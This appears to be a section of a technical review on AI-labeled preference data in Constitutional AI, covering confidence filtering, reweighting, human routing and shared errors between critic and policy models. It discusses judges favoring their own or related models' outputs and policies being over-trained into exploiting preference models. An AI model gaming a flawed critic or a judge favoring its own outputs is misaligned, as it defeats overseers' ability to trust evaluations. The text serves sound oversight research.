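Confidence doesn't always rank verdicts correctly, as Jin and colleagues found with GPT-4. Their 2026 follow-up to *Trust or Escalate* replaces the judge's own confidence with a score from a small neural network. The judge compares the same two responses many times, each time with different example judgments in its prompt, and the network takes all the resulting probabilities as input. Training uses pairs of verdicts, one that people agreed with and one that they didn't, and penalizes the network unless it scores the first higher by a certain margin. Training also adjusts this margin, since a larger one separates good verdicts from bad ones more clearly but is harder to achieve on noisy data.

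The researchers repeated Jung and colleagues' test with newer judges, an 85% target and $\delta$ at 0.1, so about 90% of the splits should succeed. With the stronger of their two sequences of judges, the results were:

| Dataset | Coverage, original confidence | Success | Coverage, learned confidence | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 34.1% | 90.8% | 38.4% | 94.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 51.8% | 90.2% | 56.4% | 92.7% |
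| Summaries | 45.8% | 73.6% | 47.6% | 79.2% |
| HH-RLHF | 31.0% | 46.9% | 36.9% | 51.6% |

Learned confidence improved both coverage and success on every dataset, but it didn't reach the promised success rate on two of them. The weakest result was on HH-RLHF, the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected from crowdworkers, which is the dataset closest to the original use of Constitutional AI. The accepted labels missed the target in almost half the splits there, even after the judges declined 63% of the pairs. The mathematical analysis limits how often the network should rank two verdicts in the wrong order, but it doesn't guarantee that the threshold will work.

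The method also needs more data and computation. It used about 3,000 extra training examples for each dataset. With five example judgments from each of five annotators, there are 155 possible sets of examples, and the method as described runs the judge once for each, compared with five runs in the original.

A developer who updates the critic should choose the threshold again. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that DPO and reinforcement learning made a 4-billion-parameter model's confidence less reliable, while ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers left it well calibrated. A critic copied from a newly trained policy could therefore need a different threshold from its predecessor.

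### What filtering removes

A confidence threshold is an imperfect filter for wrong labels because it removes the pairs on which the critic is unsure, including many that the critic labeled correctly.

Jung and colleagues collected three to five human labels for each pair in a chat dataset to see how the pairs their judges declined to label differed from the rest. On average, 81.5% of annotators sided with the majority on declined pairs, against 90.2% on accepted ones. Neither the difference in length between the responses nor the overlap in their wording had a significant effect. The judges' abstentions thus partly matched disagreement among people, which makes them useful for finding matters of taste. A factual misconception that annotators share with the judges would not produce such disagreement.

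Removing hard pairs can also deprive the preference model of useful training examples. In *Curriculum-RLAIF*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) first confirmed that hard pairs are noisier by showing that a 70-billion-parameter model labeled summaries less accurately when human annotators had been less sure of their choices. They then compared several training sets of equal size. To make easy pairs, they prompted a model to write one good response and one bad one. Hard pairs contained two ordinary responses, which are often similar in quality. Medium pairs combined an ordinary response with a deliberately good or bad one.

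The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B. Each figure is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained policy's response to the original model's.

| Training pairs for the preference model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard pairs, with Constitutional AI labels | 83% | 87% | 79% |
| Easy pairs only | 85% | 88% | 81% |
| Hard pairs, with more careful labels | 88% | 90% | 85% |
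| Easy, medium and hard pairs, easiest first | 93% | 95% | 92% |
| The same kinds of pairs, in shuffled stages | 86% | 87% | 85% |
| The same kinds of pairs, hardest first | 80% | 82% | 81% |

The more careful labels came from a critic that reasoned in writing and judged each pair in both orders. With these labels, training on hard pairs worked slightly better than training on easy pairs. The training order made a larger difference, as starting with hard pairs lowered the harmlessness result by 13 points compared with ending on them. A developer might therefore do better to save some doubtful pairs for the end of training than to discard them all.

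Lin and colleagues didn't use a confidence threshold on the critic's labels, so this is indirect evidence about the downsides of filtering. It also depends on GPT-4o's judgment. Still, it fits the earlier finding that pairs made by rewriting can be too easy to teach a preference model about close calls.

Chang, Mao and Qi (2026), in *PADMÉ*, give more direct evidence of what filters remove. They built pairs of customer-service conversations for testing AI evaluators. In each pair, they prompted the AI agent to perform better in one conversation on a quality such as friendliness or clarity, and used the intended difference as the label. Two language models then judged each pair in turn, and either could reject it by disagreeing with the label. For 150 pairs, the researchers compared the labels with the majority vote of three people.

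| Group of pairs | Number | Labels matching the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs before filtering | 150 | 73.3% |
| Rejected by the first judge | 36 | 38.9% |
| Rejected by the second judge | 10 | 80.0% |
| Kept by both judges | 104 | 84.6% |

The first judge was very useful, removing 22 wrong labels along with 14 right ones. The second removed only 2 more wrong labels, along with 8 right ones, so the remaining labels were hardly more accurate. It rejected too few labels for a precise estimate, but there's no sign that adding more such judges would keep raising accuracy.

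Of the 40 labels that disagreed with the human majority, 16 survived both judges. The intended difference and two separate models all supported these labels, so nothing in the filter marked them as doubtful. The filter didn't leave only easy pairs, since the annotators' average confidence rose by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 2. Chang and colleagues used these pairs to test evaluators and did not train a policy on them, so the effect on training is unknown.

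### Giving doubtful pairs less weight

A developer can also keep the doubtful pairs and reduce their influence. In DPO, this means multiplying each pair's loss by a weight. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, worked out what the weights can achieve. Let $q$ be the share of labels that favor response A over response B. Let $g^+$ be the weight on labels for A, and $g^-$ the weight on labels for B. The gap between the two responses' implied scores that minimizes the loss is

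$$u^* = \ln\frac{q}{1-q} + \ln\frac{g^+}{g^-}.$$

If both weights are equal, the second term is zero. The pair then has less influence relative to other pairs, but its own target stays the same. To correct a biased label, the developer must give more weight to the right answer than to the wrong one, and so needs some idea of which answer is right. If 97% of the labels favor the 24-hour advice, each label for calling the police would need about 32 times the weight to bring the target to a tie. If all the labels do, no choice of weights can produce a tie.

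Qu and colleagues trained a small network to set the weights without any trusted labels. They translated each prompt into Chinese and back, then adjusted the weights so that the policy's preference between the two responses would stay the same. To test the network, they reversed 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels at random. On summaries with 20% reversed, the network gave correct labels an average weight of 0.72 and reversed ones 0.33. On helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues with 40% reversed, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so the network could barely distinguish them.

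The network learned only from pairs on which the policy's confidence passed a threshold. On summaries with 20% of labels reversed, thresholds of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70 gave win rates of 55%, 62% and 51% over ordinary DPO. Setting the threshold too low let in unreliable examples, while setting it too high left too few examples. The best threshold sometimes differed between datasets and noise levels.

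Random reversals are easier to detect than a shared error because they conflict with the pattern in the other labels, while a consistent misconception creates its own pattern. Translating the question about a missing relative into Chinese and back probably wouldn't change which answer the policy prefers, so the method wouldn't reduce that label's weight.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, weight pairs by agreement among several human annotators. Their method estimates each annotator's reliability and the likely correct labels together, then drops pairs that it predicts are ties. For each remaining pair, it calculates an agreement score $s$, from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous vote, and sets the weight to

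$$\tilde s = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(s/\lambda) + 1\big).$$

The constant $\lambda$ controls how sharply the weight rises. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 and equally reliable annotators, a 5–0 vote gets a weight of 0.98 and a 3–2 vote gets 0.53. Because the weight never falls below 0.5, the method retains much of the information in disputed human labels, which fits Pace and colleagues' suggestion that people's close calls are worth keeping. Using several related critics in place of the annotators would be riskier, because the method could count their shared errors as reliable agreement.

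### Sending pairs to people

The simplest way to choose which pairs people label is to send them those with confidence below the threshold, as in the multi-expert method described above. Miranda and colleagues' hybrid approach instead chooses pairs by how much human labels are predicted to improve the preference model. A human label can be useful even when the critic is fairly confident about the pair.

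*Skywork-Reward-V2* gives an idea of how much a small amount of human work can achieve. It used fewer than 20 trained annotators, and each pair took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. Annotators fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, about 2% of the 26 million in the final training set. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the initial human-labeled set produced almost no improvement, while adding checked pairs steadily improved performance. This is strong evidence for checking the data, but it doesn't isolate the effect of sending uncertain pairs to people.

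Routing by confidence can miss pairs in a blind spot that the critic shares with the policy. In an invented example, a critic labels 10,000 pairs, and 1,000 of them are in such a blind spot.

| Type of pair | Number | Accuracy | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, critic confident | 6,000 | 95% | 300 |
| Ordinary, critic unsure | 3,000 | 65% | 1,050 |
| Blind spot, critic confident | 800 | 10% | 720 |
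| Blind spot, critic unsure | 200 | 40% | 120 |

In all, 2,190 labels (21.9%) are wrong, and 840 of those errors are in the blind spot. Keeping only the confident pairs leaves 6,800 pairs, for 68% coverage, and lowers the error rate to 15.0%, or 1,020 errors. Most of the errors this removes are outside the blind spot, so the blind spot's share of errors rises from 38% to 71%, or 720 of the 1,020.

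Neither a calibration check nor an agreement guarantee would reveal the critic's blind spot, where only 10% of its confident labels are right. Confident labels are right 85% of the time overall, so a stated confidence of 85% would be perfectly calibrated. In a typical random sample of 500 pairs, the critic would be confident on about 340 and wrong on about 51 of those. Jung and colleagues' procedure would put the upper limit on the error rate at about 18%, so it would accept this threshold for an 80% agreement target. The guarantee would hold on average across all the confident labels.

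The same confidence scores leave different errors depending on how the developer uses them. For this comparison, assume that human labels are always right and that the developer can afford 3,200 of them, which is the number of unsure pairs.

| What the developer does | Error rate in training data | Wrong labels left in the blind spot | Blind spot's share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps every synthetic label | 21.9% | 840 | 38% |
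| Gives unsure pairs half weight | 19.1% (weighted) | 840, of which 120 at half weight | 49% |
| Drops unsure pairs | 15.0% | 720 | 71% |
| Sends unsure pairs to people | 10.2% | 720 | 71% |
| Sends 3,200 random pairs to people | 14.9% | about 571 | 38% |

Sending the low-confidence pairs to people gives the lowest error rate, but it corrects only 120 of the 840 errors in the blind spot. Random selection corrects about 269. At the $1.30 per label that Banerjee and colleagues estimated, either choice costs $4,160. Selecting pairs by low confidence works well for finding the critic's ordinary mistakes, but a developer who also wants to find shared errors has to spend some of that budget on pairs the critic labels with high confidence.

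## Measuring whether the critic and the policy make the same mistakes

The example with 10,000 pairs used an assumed size for the blind spot. In practice, a developer has to measure it, preferably before training, because training on the critic's labels can make shared errors more common. The basic method is to collect questions with trusted answers, have the policy and the critic judge them separately, and count how often each is wrong and how often both are wrong on the same question.

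### Accuracy, correlation and overlap

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the arithmetic for the simplest case, in which two models judge whether the same claims are true. Of the false claims, let $p_1$ be the share that the policy accepts and $p_2$ the share that the critic accepts. The share that both accept is

$$\text{shared error} = p_1 p_2 + \rho\, s_1 s_2, \qquad s_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}.$$

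The product $p_1 p_2$ is the overlap expected by chance. The rest comes from the error correlation $\rho$, which is zero if the models' errors are independent.

Suppose the policy accepts 20% of false claims, the critic accepts 10%, and the correlation is 0.3. Then $s_1$ is 0.4 and $s_2$ is 0.3, so the shared error is

$$0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.02 + 0.036 = 0.056.$$

Out of 1,000 false claims, the critic accepts 100 and the policy accepts 200. Both accept 56 of the same claims, compared with 20 if their errors were independent. Comparing their verdicts therefore exposes only 44% of the critic's errors, whereas it would expose 80% if the errors were independent. For training, the share of the policy's errors that the critic accepts matters more. That share is 28%, compared with 10% under independence.

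| Error correlation | Shared error | Critic's errors exposed by disagreement | Policy's errors that the critic accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 80% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 3.2% | 68% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 5.6% | 44% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 8.0% | 20% | 40% |
| 0.67 (the maximum) | 10.0% | 0% | 50% |

The rate of shared errors can't exceed the error rate of the more accurate model, so the correlation here can be at most 0.67. If the critic were an exact copy of the policy and judged the claims in the same way, their error rates would be equal and the correlation would be 1. The two would then never disagree, so disagreements couldn't be used to find errors.

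Even a critic that is a copy of the policy usually catches something, because it works from different instructions. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared the defects that pairs of AI reviewers found. When both reviewers ran on the same model, the defects that both found made up only 52.2% of the defects that either found.

A more independent critic isn't always better. If the developer replaced the critic with one that had a correlation of only 0.1 but accepted 25% of false claims, shared error would rise from 5.6% to 6.7%.

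The sample also has to be fairly large. A measured rate of 5.6% has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 false claims, but about 4.5 points with 100, which is too wide to distinguish a correlation of 0.3 from none.

### Shared error in 15 models

Gorbett and colleagues measured shared error in 15 open models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Qwen and GPT-J families. The claims they used came from five datasets: short factual statements, answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, yes-or-no questions about a passage, inferences from one text to another, and the sentiment of film reviews. This gave 498 combinations of a model pair and a dataset.

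They measured each model's verdict by its probability of answering "Yes" when asked if the claim was true, and separately with a linear probe. A linear probe is a simple classifier, trained here to tell true claims from false ones using the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. They used two kinds of probe, mass-mean and logistic.

On average, two probes both accepted about 9% of false claims. Their errors were positively correlated in at least 89% of the combinations, and disagreement between the probes exposed only about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors. The 44% in the worked example is therefore fairly realistic.

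The models' written answers did worse than the probes. Pairs of models both accepted 30.2% of false claims, largely because the models said "Yes" too often. When the researchers adjusted the cutoff so that each model said "Yes" as often as its mass-mean probe did, this fell to 13.3%, compared with 9.1% for the probes. The adjusted figure was 21.0% on the dataset of common misconceptions. The probes did better almost entirely because they were more accurate, since their errors were at least as correlated as those of the written answers. A critic in Constitutional AI gives its verdict in text or token probabilities, so the higher figures for written answers are probably more relevant.

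As a precaution, developers often choose a critic from a different model family than the policy, assuming it will make different mistakes.

| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Shared error, mass-mean probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Shared error, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Errors were clearly less correlated in cross-family pairs than in same-family pairs, but shared error was nearly the same. This is partly because two of the five families had only one model each, and these two models, which were less accurate than average, appeared only in cross-family pairs. Without them, shared error with logistic probes was 8.4% for both kinds of pair, and with mass-mean probes it was still only about one percentage point lower for cross-family pairs.

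In the formula, correlation accounts for only about half of the overlap, so cutting correlation by a quarter reduces the overlap only slightly. Shared error ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs of models. A developer will learn far more by measuring the actual pair than by only checking that the two models come from different companies.

The researchers suspect that errors cluster on claims that are hard for every model, such as popular misconceptions. That would explain why changing model families helps so little, although they didn't test this directly.

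They also tried to find the shared errors among the claims that both probes accepted. With mass-mean probes, a detector trained on examples from the same dataset had an AUROC of 0.82. Of the tenth of accepted claims that it ranked most suspicious, 31% to 48% were false, depending on the dataset, compared with 5% to 18% of a random selection. On unfamiliar datasets, its AUROC fell to about 0.64. A logistic probe trained only to recognize true claims did better than the detector within a dataset, with an AUROC of 0.90, and using both models' activations was no better than using one model's. A more accurate judge was apparently the best way to find a weak critic's shared errors.

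### A lower bound without labels

All these measurements require trusted answers, which developers often don't have. Gorbett and colleagues therefore developed a lower bound on shared error that doesn't require them. It uses pairs of contradictory claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so a model that accepts both has made an error. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, and a developer can detect it without knowing which claim is false.

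Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs, and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim. The lower bound is 6%, while the actual shared error rate is 10%.

In the other four pairs, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. If both models do this, their answers are consistent and can't be distinguished from two correct answers without labels. In the missing-person example, a policy and a critic that share the misconception would both accept the claim that you must wait 24 hours and reject the claim that you can report right away, so the bound wouldn't count the error.

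The researchers applied the bound to four of the datasets. With the models' ordinary written answers, it captured 71% to 98% of shared error, partly because models that say "Yes" too often contradict themselves a lot. After the adjustment for this habit, it captured 30% to 78%. With probes trained on both claims in each pair, it captured 5% to 77%. The researchers left out the fifth dataset, which is built around common misconceptions, because its answers don't form exact opposites, so the bound is untested on the kind of error that matters most here.

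The lower bound is least informative for the best critics, because a critic that rarely contradicts itself will have a bound near zero however many errors it shares with the policy. Without labels, there is no useful upper bound either, since any claim that both models accept could be false. The method can therefore reveal shared errors but can't rule them out. A high value proves that the models share errors only if the claims in each pair can't both be true. Otherwise, correct answers could be counted as contradictions.

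### Capability and similar errors

Two models that both misjudge a true-or-false claim necessarily give the same wrong answer. On multiple-choice questions they can choose different wrong answers, so agreement on one is stronger evidence of a common cause. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models on one public leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice among the wrong options. That leaderboard had 71 models and 14,042 questions. On another, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

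Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also did, even after the researchers accounted for company, architecture and size.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. They compare how often two models agree, $c_{\text{obs}}$, with how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree, $c_{\text{exp}}$:

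$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, they would both be right 64% of the time and choose the same wrong answer 1.3% of the time, so they would agree on 65.3% of questions. If they instead agree on 75%, $\kappa$ is about 0.28. The full measure uses each model's probabilities for all the options instead of only its top choice.

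Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. Mistakes were more similar among the more accurate models. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

This makes it harder to solve the problem by choosing a stronger critic. In the earlier example, suppose a developer switches to a critic that accepts 5% of false claims instead of 10%, but the correlation rises from 0.3 to 0.4. The shared error rate falls only from 5.6% to 4.5%. Disagreement between the policy and the new critic would expose just 10% of the critic's errors.

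Similarity also seems to reduce how much one model can learn from another's labels. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The larger model improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but only −0.35 after controlling for the models' difference in accuracy. The researchers could not make two models less alike without also changing their abilities, so neither correlation proves that similarity caused the smaller gains.

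### Judging relatives

Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark other models' written answers as right or wrong, without access to the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. Across all nine judges, models that made mistakes similar to the judge's own received higher scores, even after the researchers controlled for the graded model's accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65.

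Kim and colleagues graded models by checking whether their multiple-choice answers matched those of a judge model. This method overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially related ones, and understated the accuracy of stronger models.

A judge approves a wrong answer when it makes the same mistake as the model, and rejects a correct answer when it alone is wrong. Suppose the model errs on 20% of questions with two possible answers, and the judge errs on 10%. If the correlation between their errors is 0.3, the judge wrongly approves 5.6% of the answers and wrongly rejects 4.4%, so the model's measured accuracy is 81.2% when its true accuracy is 80%. If the errors were independent, the judge would wrongly approve 2% and wrongly reject 8%, and the measured accuracy would be 74%.

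An accuracy score can therefore look about right even when the critic and the policy share many errors. It can also misrepresent a policy's progress, because the score falls when the policy learns the right answer where the critic is wrong.

### Confident errors that other judges repeat

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tests whether a differently designed judge makes different mistakes. It compares three language models with two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. The language models are GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and the decision models are TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider. The judges applied written criteria to essays, chatbot replies and other texts from nine datasets, and the researchers compared each judge's 5,003 verdicts with human labels.

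For each of the seven datasets that used rating scales, the researchers took Jev's 12 most confident errors and checked the three language models' verdicts on the same items. Of these 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. The expected rate if the errors were independent was 50.3%, which the researchers estimated from how often each language model gave that same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human label. The language models repeated 86.5% of the Decider's most confident errors, compared with an expected 47.9%.

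More reasoning didn't help. The language models repeated 97.2% of Jev's confident errors at a higher reasoning setting, and more expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8%.

The language models repeated Jev's errors most often where Jev was most confident. In its top confidence band, they repeated 80.5% to 92.8% of its errors, depending on the dataset. A confidence threshold keeps these verdicts. When the researchers simulated sending Jev's less confident verdicts to one of the three original language models, accuracy rose by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with a threshold chosen in hindsight.

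Some of these errors may not be errors. Jev made 72 confident mistakes on datasets with several human raters, and 62 of them were on items where the raters disagreed. The judges may also have lacked conventions that the human raters knew. On one set of learners' essays, 36.3% of the human ratings were in the top two levels, compared with at most 4.2% for Jev and each of the three language models. If a rubric doesn't explain what a top rating requires, unrelated judges could all be too strict.

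Shared training data could also contribute. Jev's training data is not public. The Decider's published training code uses labels from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the same family as one of the three language models in the test, so a judge from another company may still have learned some of its standards from the same source.

A constitution can leave out conventions too. Two critics that misinterpret the same vague principle in the same way would share an error even if they had nothing else in common.

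### Liking the style or missing the fault

A critic can prefer the policy's response because of its style or because the critic fails to detect a fault in it. Only the second case is a shared error. The preference label is the same in both cases, so finding the cause requires extra tests.

#### Self-preference

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) defines self-preference as a model's tendency to favor its own text over text from people or other models. The paper names Constitutional AI as one of the methods that could suffer from it. When GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 compared their own summaries of news articles with summaries by each other and by people, all three favored their own. GPT-4 could also tell its summaries from the rest 73.5% of the time.

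The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to change how well they recognized their own summaries. Self-preference rose and fell with recognition. This suggests that recognition contributes to the preference, although the researchers say it isn't proof. News summaries by capable models probably contain few outright mistakes, so these results are more informative about style than about missed faults.

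Later studies often counted a judge as biased when it chose its own wrong answer over another model's right one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a judge might do this because it can't tell which answer is right. Their control replaces the judge's wrong answer with a different model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge chooses that answer over the right one just as often, authorship doesn't explain why it chose its own.

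The table shows the results for three judges on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Judge | Average probability of choosing its own wrong answer | Another model's wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.5% | 35.2% | 0.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 points |

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the control. Most of the apparent self-preference came from judges that couldn't recognize a wrong answer, whoever had written it. This is not very reassuring for training, because a critic that misses the policy's mistakes because it can't recognize them rewards them just as much as a biased critic does, and hiding which model wrote an answer won't help.

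The remaining bias tended to be larger in larger models. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) likewise found that stronger models made fewer mistakes, but when they were wrong, they favored their own answers more. It also found that long written reasoning before the verdict reduced this bias. Roytburg and colleagues, with their control in place, got inconsistent results from written reasoning, which increased self-preference in some Qwen models.

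Clear criteria don't eliminate the bias either. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program could check, such as whether code passes a test. For each judge, they divided the rate at which it overlooked failures in its own output by the rate for unrelated models:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{share of its own failures that the judge passes}}{\text{share of unrelated models' failures that it passes}}.$$

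A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On programming tests, GPT-5's verdicts were 97% accurate overall, but its ratio was about 20. GPT-5 may have misunderstood a problem in the same way when writing the code and when judging it, and the ratio can't separate that shared error from a liking for its own style. On simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, only two of the 12 judges had a ratio significantly above 1. This fits the earlier finding that models rarely rejected corrections out of preference for their own drafts.

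Self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points on medical conversations, where the criteria were more subjective. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own medical answer higher than outside judges did, and that judges favored answers from their own model family by about as much. Telling the judges who had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, though the researchers had expected an increase, so hiding the names offers little protection.

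#### Preference leakage

A critic may also favor a policy trained on its writing. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained small student models on the answers. The three large models compared the students' responses.

The researchers measured the bias by comparing each student's win rate when judged by its own teacher with its average win rate across both teachers. For example, if a student wins 60% of comparisons judged by its own teacher and 40% of those judged by the rival teacher, its average is 50%, and its win rate under its own teacher is 20% higher than that average. The leakage score is the mean of this percentage over the two students.

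| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The data's author was itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

These figures are for students of GPT-4o and Gemini. The score was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama, so leakage doesn't affect every pair of models.

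Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers gave the score of 23.6%, but DPO on the teacher's preference labels gave only 5.2%. If the same pattern holds in Constitutional AI, training on the critic's revisions in stage one would pass on more of its style than training on its preference labels in stage two.

The teachers favored their students' responses even though they could not reliably recognize them. Much of the preference came from surface features. In a follow-up test with GPT and Gemini, the preference score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the responses to remove their style, and to 9.8% when their formatting was removed. The reductions were smaller for Llama and Gemini. The remaining preference could reflect content, including mistakes that the student learned from its teacher.

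#### Telling them apart

A developer can combine these two controls on pairs with known answers. In the missing-person example, the critic prefers the policy's advice to wait 24 hours. The developer could have an unrelated model rewrite both responses in a plain style without changing the advice, and replace the policy's response with the same bad advice from another model. If the critic still prefers waiting, it shares the policy's misconception. If it switches to the correct response, style or authorship probably determined its original preference.

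Another useful test uses pairs in which both responses are correct and only one comes from the policy. A critic that consistently chooses the policy's response in these pairs is biased toward the policy's style, but this result doesn't show whether the critic would catch the policy's mistakes.

### Judgments of harm

Most of this evidence comes from fixed questions with known answers, but a critic in Constitutional AI usually judges open-ended responses under principles that are open to interpretation. The formula still applies if the developer can say which verdicts are wrong, but people may disagree about which ones are.

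*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) had four annotators use a detailed written constitution to label 392 conversations for harm. They still disagreed. For example, one annotator differed from the other three on a request to download a copyrighted movie for free, although the constitution listed piracy among the subjects it covered. When two models disagreed about other conversations, the constitution often settled which was right, but some cases remained ambiguous. In one, the request had a plausible lawful purpose, which the constitution accepted, but the word "undetectable" suggested an attempt to evade the law. If both models had given the same verdict on that request, nobody could have determined whether they had made the same mistake.

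Language models also disagree with each other about safety. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compared six of them on about 350 prompts in six languages. The models were better at identifying explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. Their disagreement means they don't all make the same mistakes, but without trusted labels the study can't show how often they were wrong about the same prompt. Shared errors may be a particular risk with regulated advice, because a critic needs to know the relevant facts and rules to see what is wrong with a confident answer.

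Kim and colleagues found some evidence of shared errors on a task without a single correct answer. Twenty models rated how well 60 resumes matched 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the pairs themselves. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences from the researchers' ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. This probably overstates the models' shared error, because an odd human rating makes both models look wrong in the same direction.

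Gorbett and colleagues' setup also differs from training because both models judged the same prewritten claims, whereas in training the critic judges what the policy writes. They expect that errors may be more correlated when one model judges the other's output, but they didn't test this. For Constitutional AI, the most direct measure would be the share of the policy's violations that the critic accepts. The developer would sample responses from the policy, have trained people mark the ones that clearly violate the constitution, and then run the critic on the same responses. In the worked example, that share was 28%. None of these studies reports this share for a policy and a critic working under a constitution.

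## Checking the labels as training changes the policy

A developer who measures the critic's errors before training learns how the critic judges the responses the policy gives at that point. Training then makes the responses that the critic scores highly more common, including bad ones that it overrates, so a mistake that hardly affected the original labels can affect a large share of later ones.

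### How a rare error becomes common

Suppose that, before training, 2% of the policy's answers to the question about a missing relative recommend waiting 24 hours. The critic prefers this advice to the correct advice but judges everything else correctly. If the developer checks random pairs of answers to this question, about 4% will contain one answer of each kind, so the critic will look 96% accurate.

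Suppose the preference model learns to score the bad advice 0.4 higher than the good advice. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the formula for the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the bad advice by $e^{0.4/0.1}$, or about 55, which raises its share of the answers from 2% to about 53%. About half of all random pairs then contain one answer of each kind. The critic mislabels all of these pairs, so its accuracy on this question falls from 96% to 50%, even though it would still judge each individual answer as before. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, but it moves in the same direction.

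A critic can also become less accurate through ordinary distribution shift, when the prompts are new or the policy's writing style changes. This may make it too strict or too lenient. Selection shifts its errors only toward leniency, because training reinforces the bad answers that the critic over-rates and discourages the good ones that it under-rates.

Running the critic on recent responses can update the preference model when the policy's prompts or style have changed since the preference model was trained. It doesn't correct for selection, in which training favors responses that the critic misjudges, because the critic makes the same error when it labels the new responses.

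An experiment can help separate these causes. If the prompts and the critic stay the same, and the critic accepts more of the policy's wrong answers after training, the answers must have changed. The experimenter can then train a second policy the same way, but reward it for correct answers. If the critic doesn't accept more of that policy's wrong answers after training, selection is a better explanation than an unfamiliar style.

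### Signs of over-training in 2022

Bai and colleagues expected their response pairs to match the policy's own responses early in reinforcement learning, but made no such claim about the later phases. Reinforcement learning also added 965,442 model-written prompts to the 318,127 from the earlier stages, so about three quarters of the prompts had no preference label and were new to the preference model. The added prompts may not have differed much from the original ones, since a model had also written many of those.

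The researchers found that a policy trained for too long became overly harsh in response to harmful prompts, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its responses to red-team prompts. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one policy correctly rejected the idea, then assured the user of their worth and offered to listen. The researchers call this an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

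Checking labels one at a time could easily miss this problem. In a single comparison, a kind sentence may be a good reason to prefer one response. The fault appears only when someone reads many responses and finds the same sentence in most of them. Bai and colleagues also warn, citing their earlier work, that preference models become less well calibrated at high scores, and training moves the policy toward high scores.

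The experiment is good evidence that over-training happens, but the paper doesn't report how often the stock phrases appeared or when they began, so developers can't use it to decide when to stop training. It also doesn't separate the effects of selection from those of new prompts and styles.

### A replication with a small model

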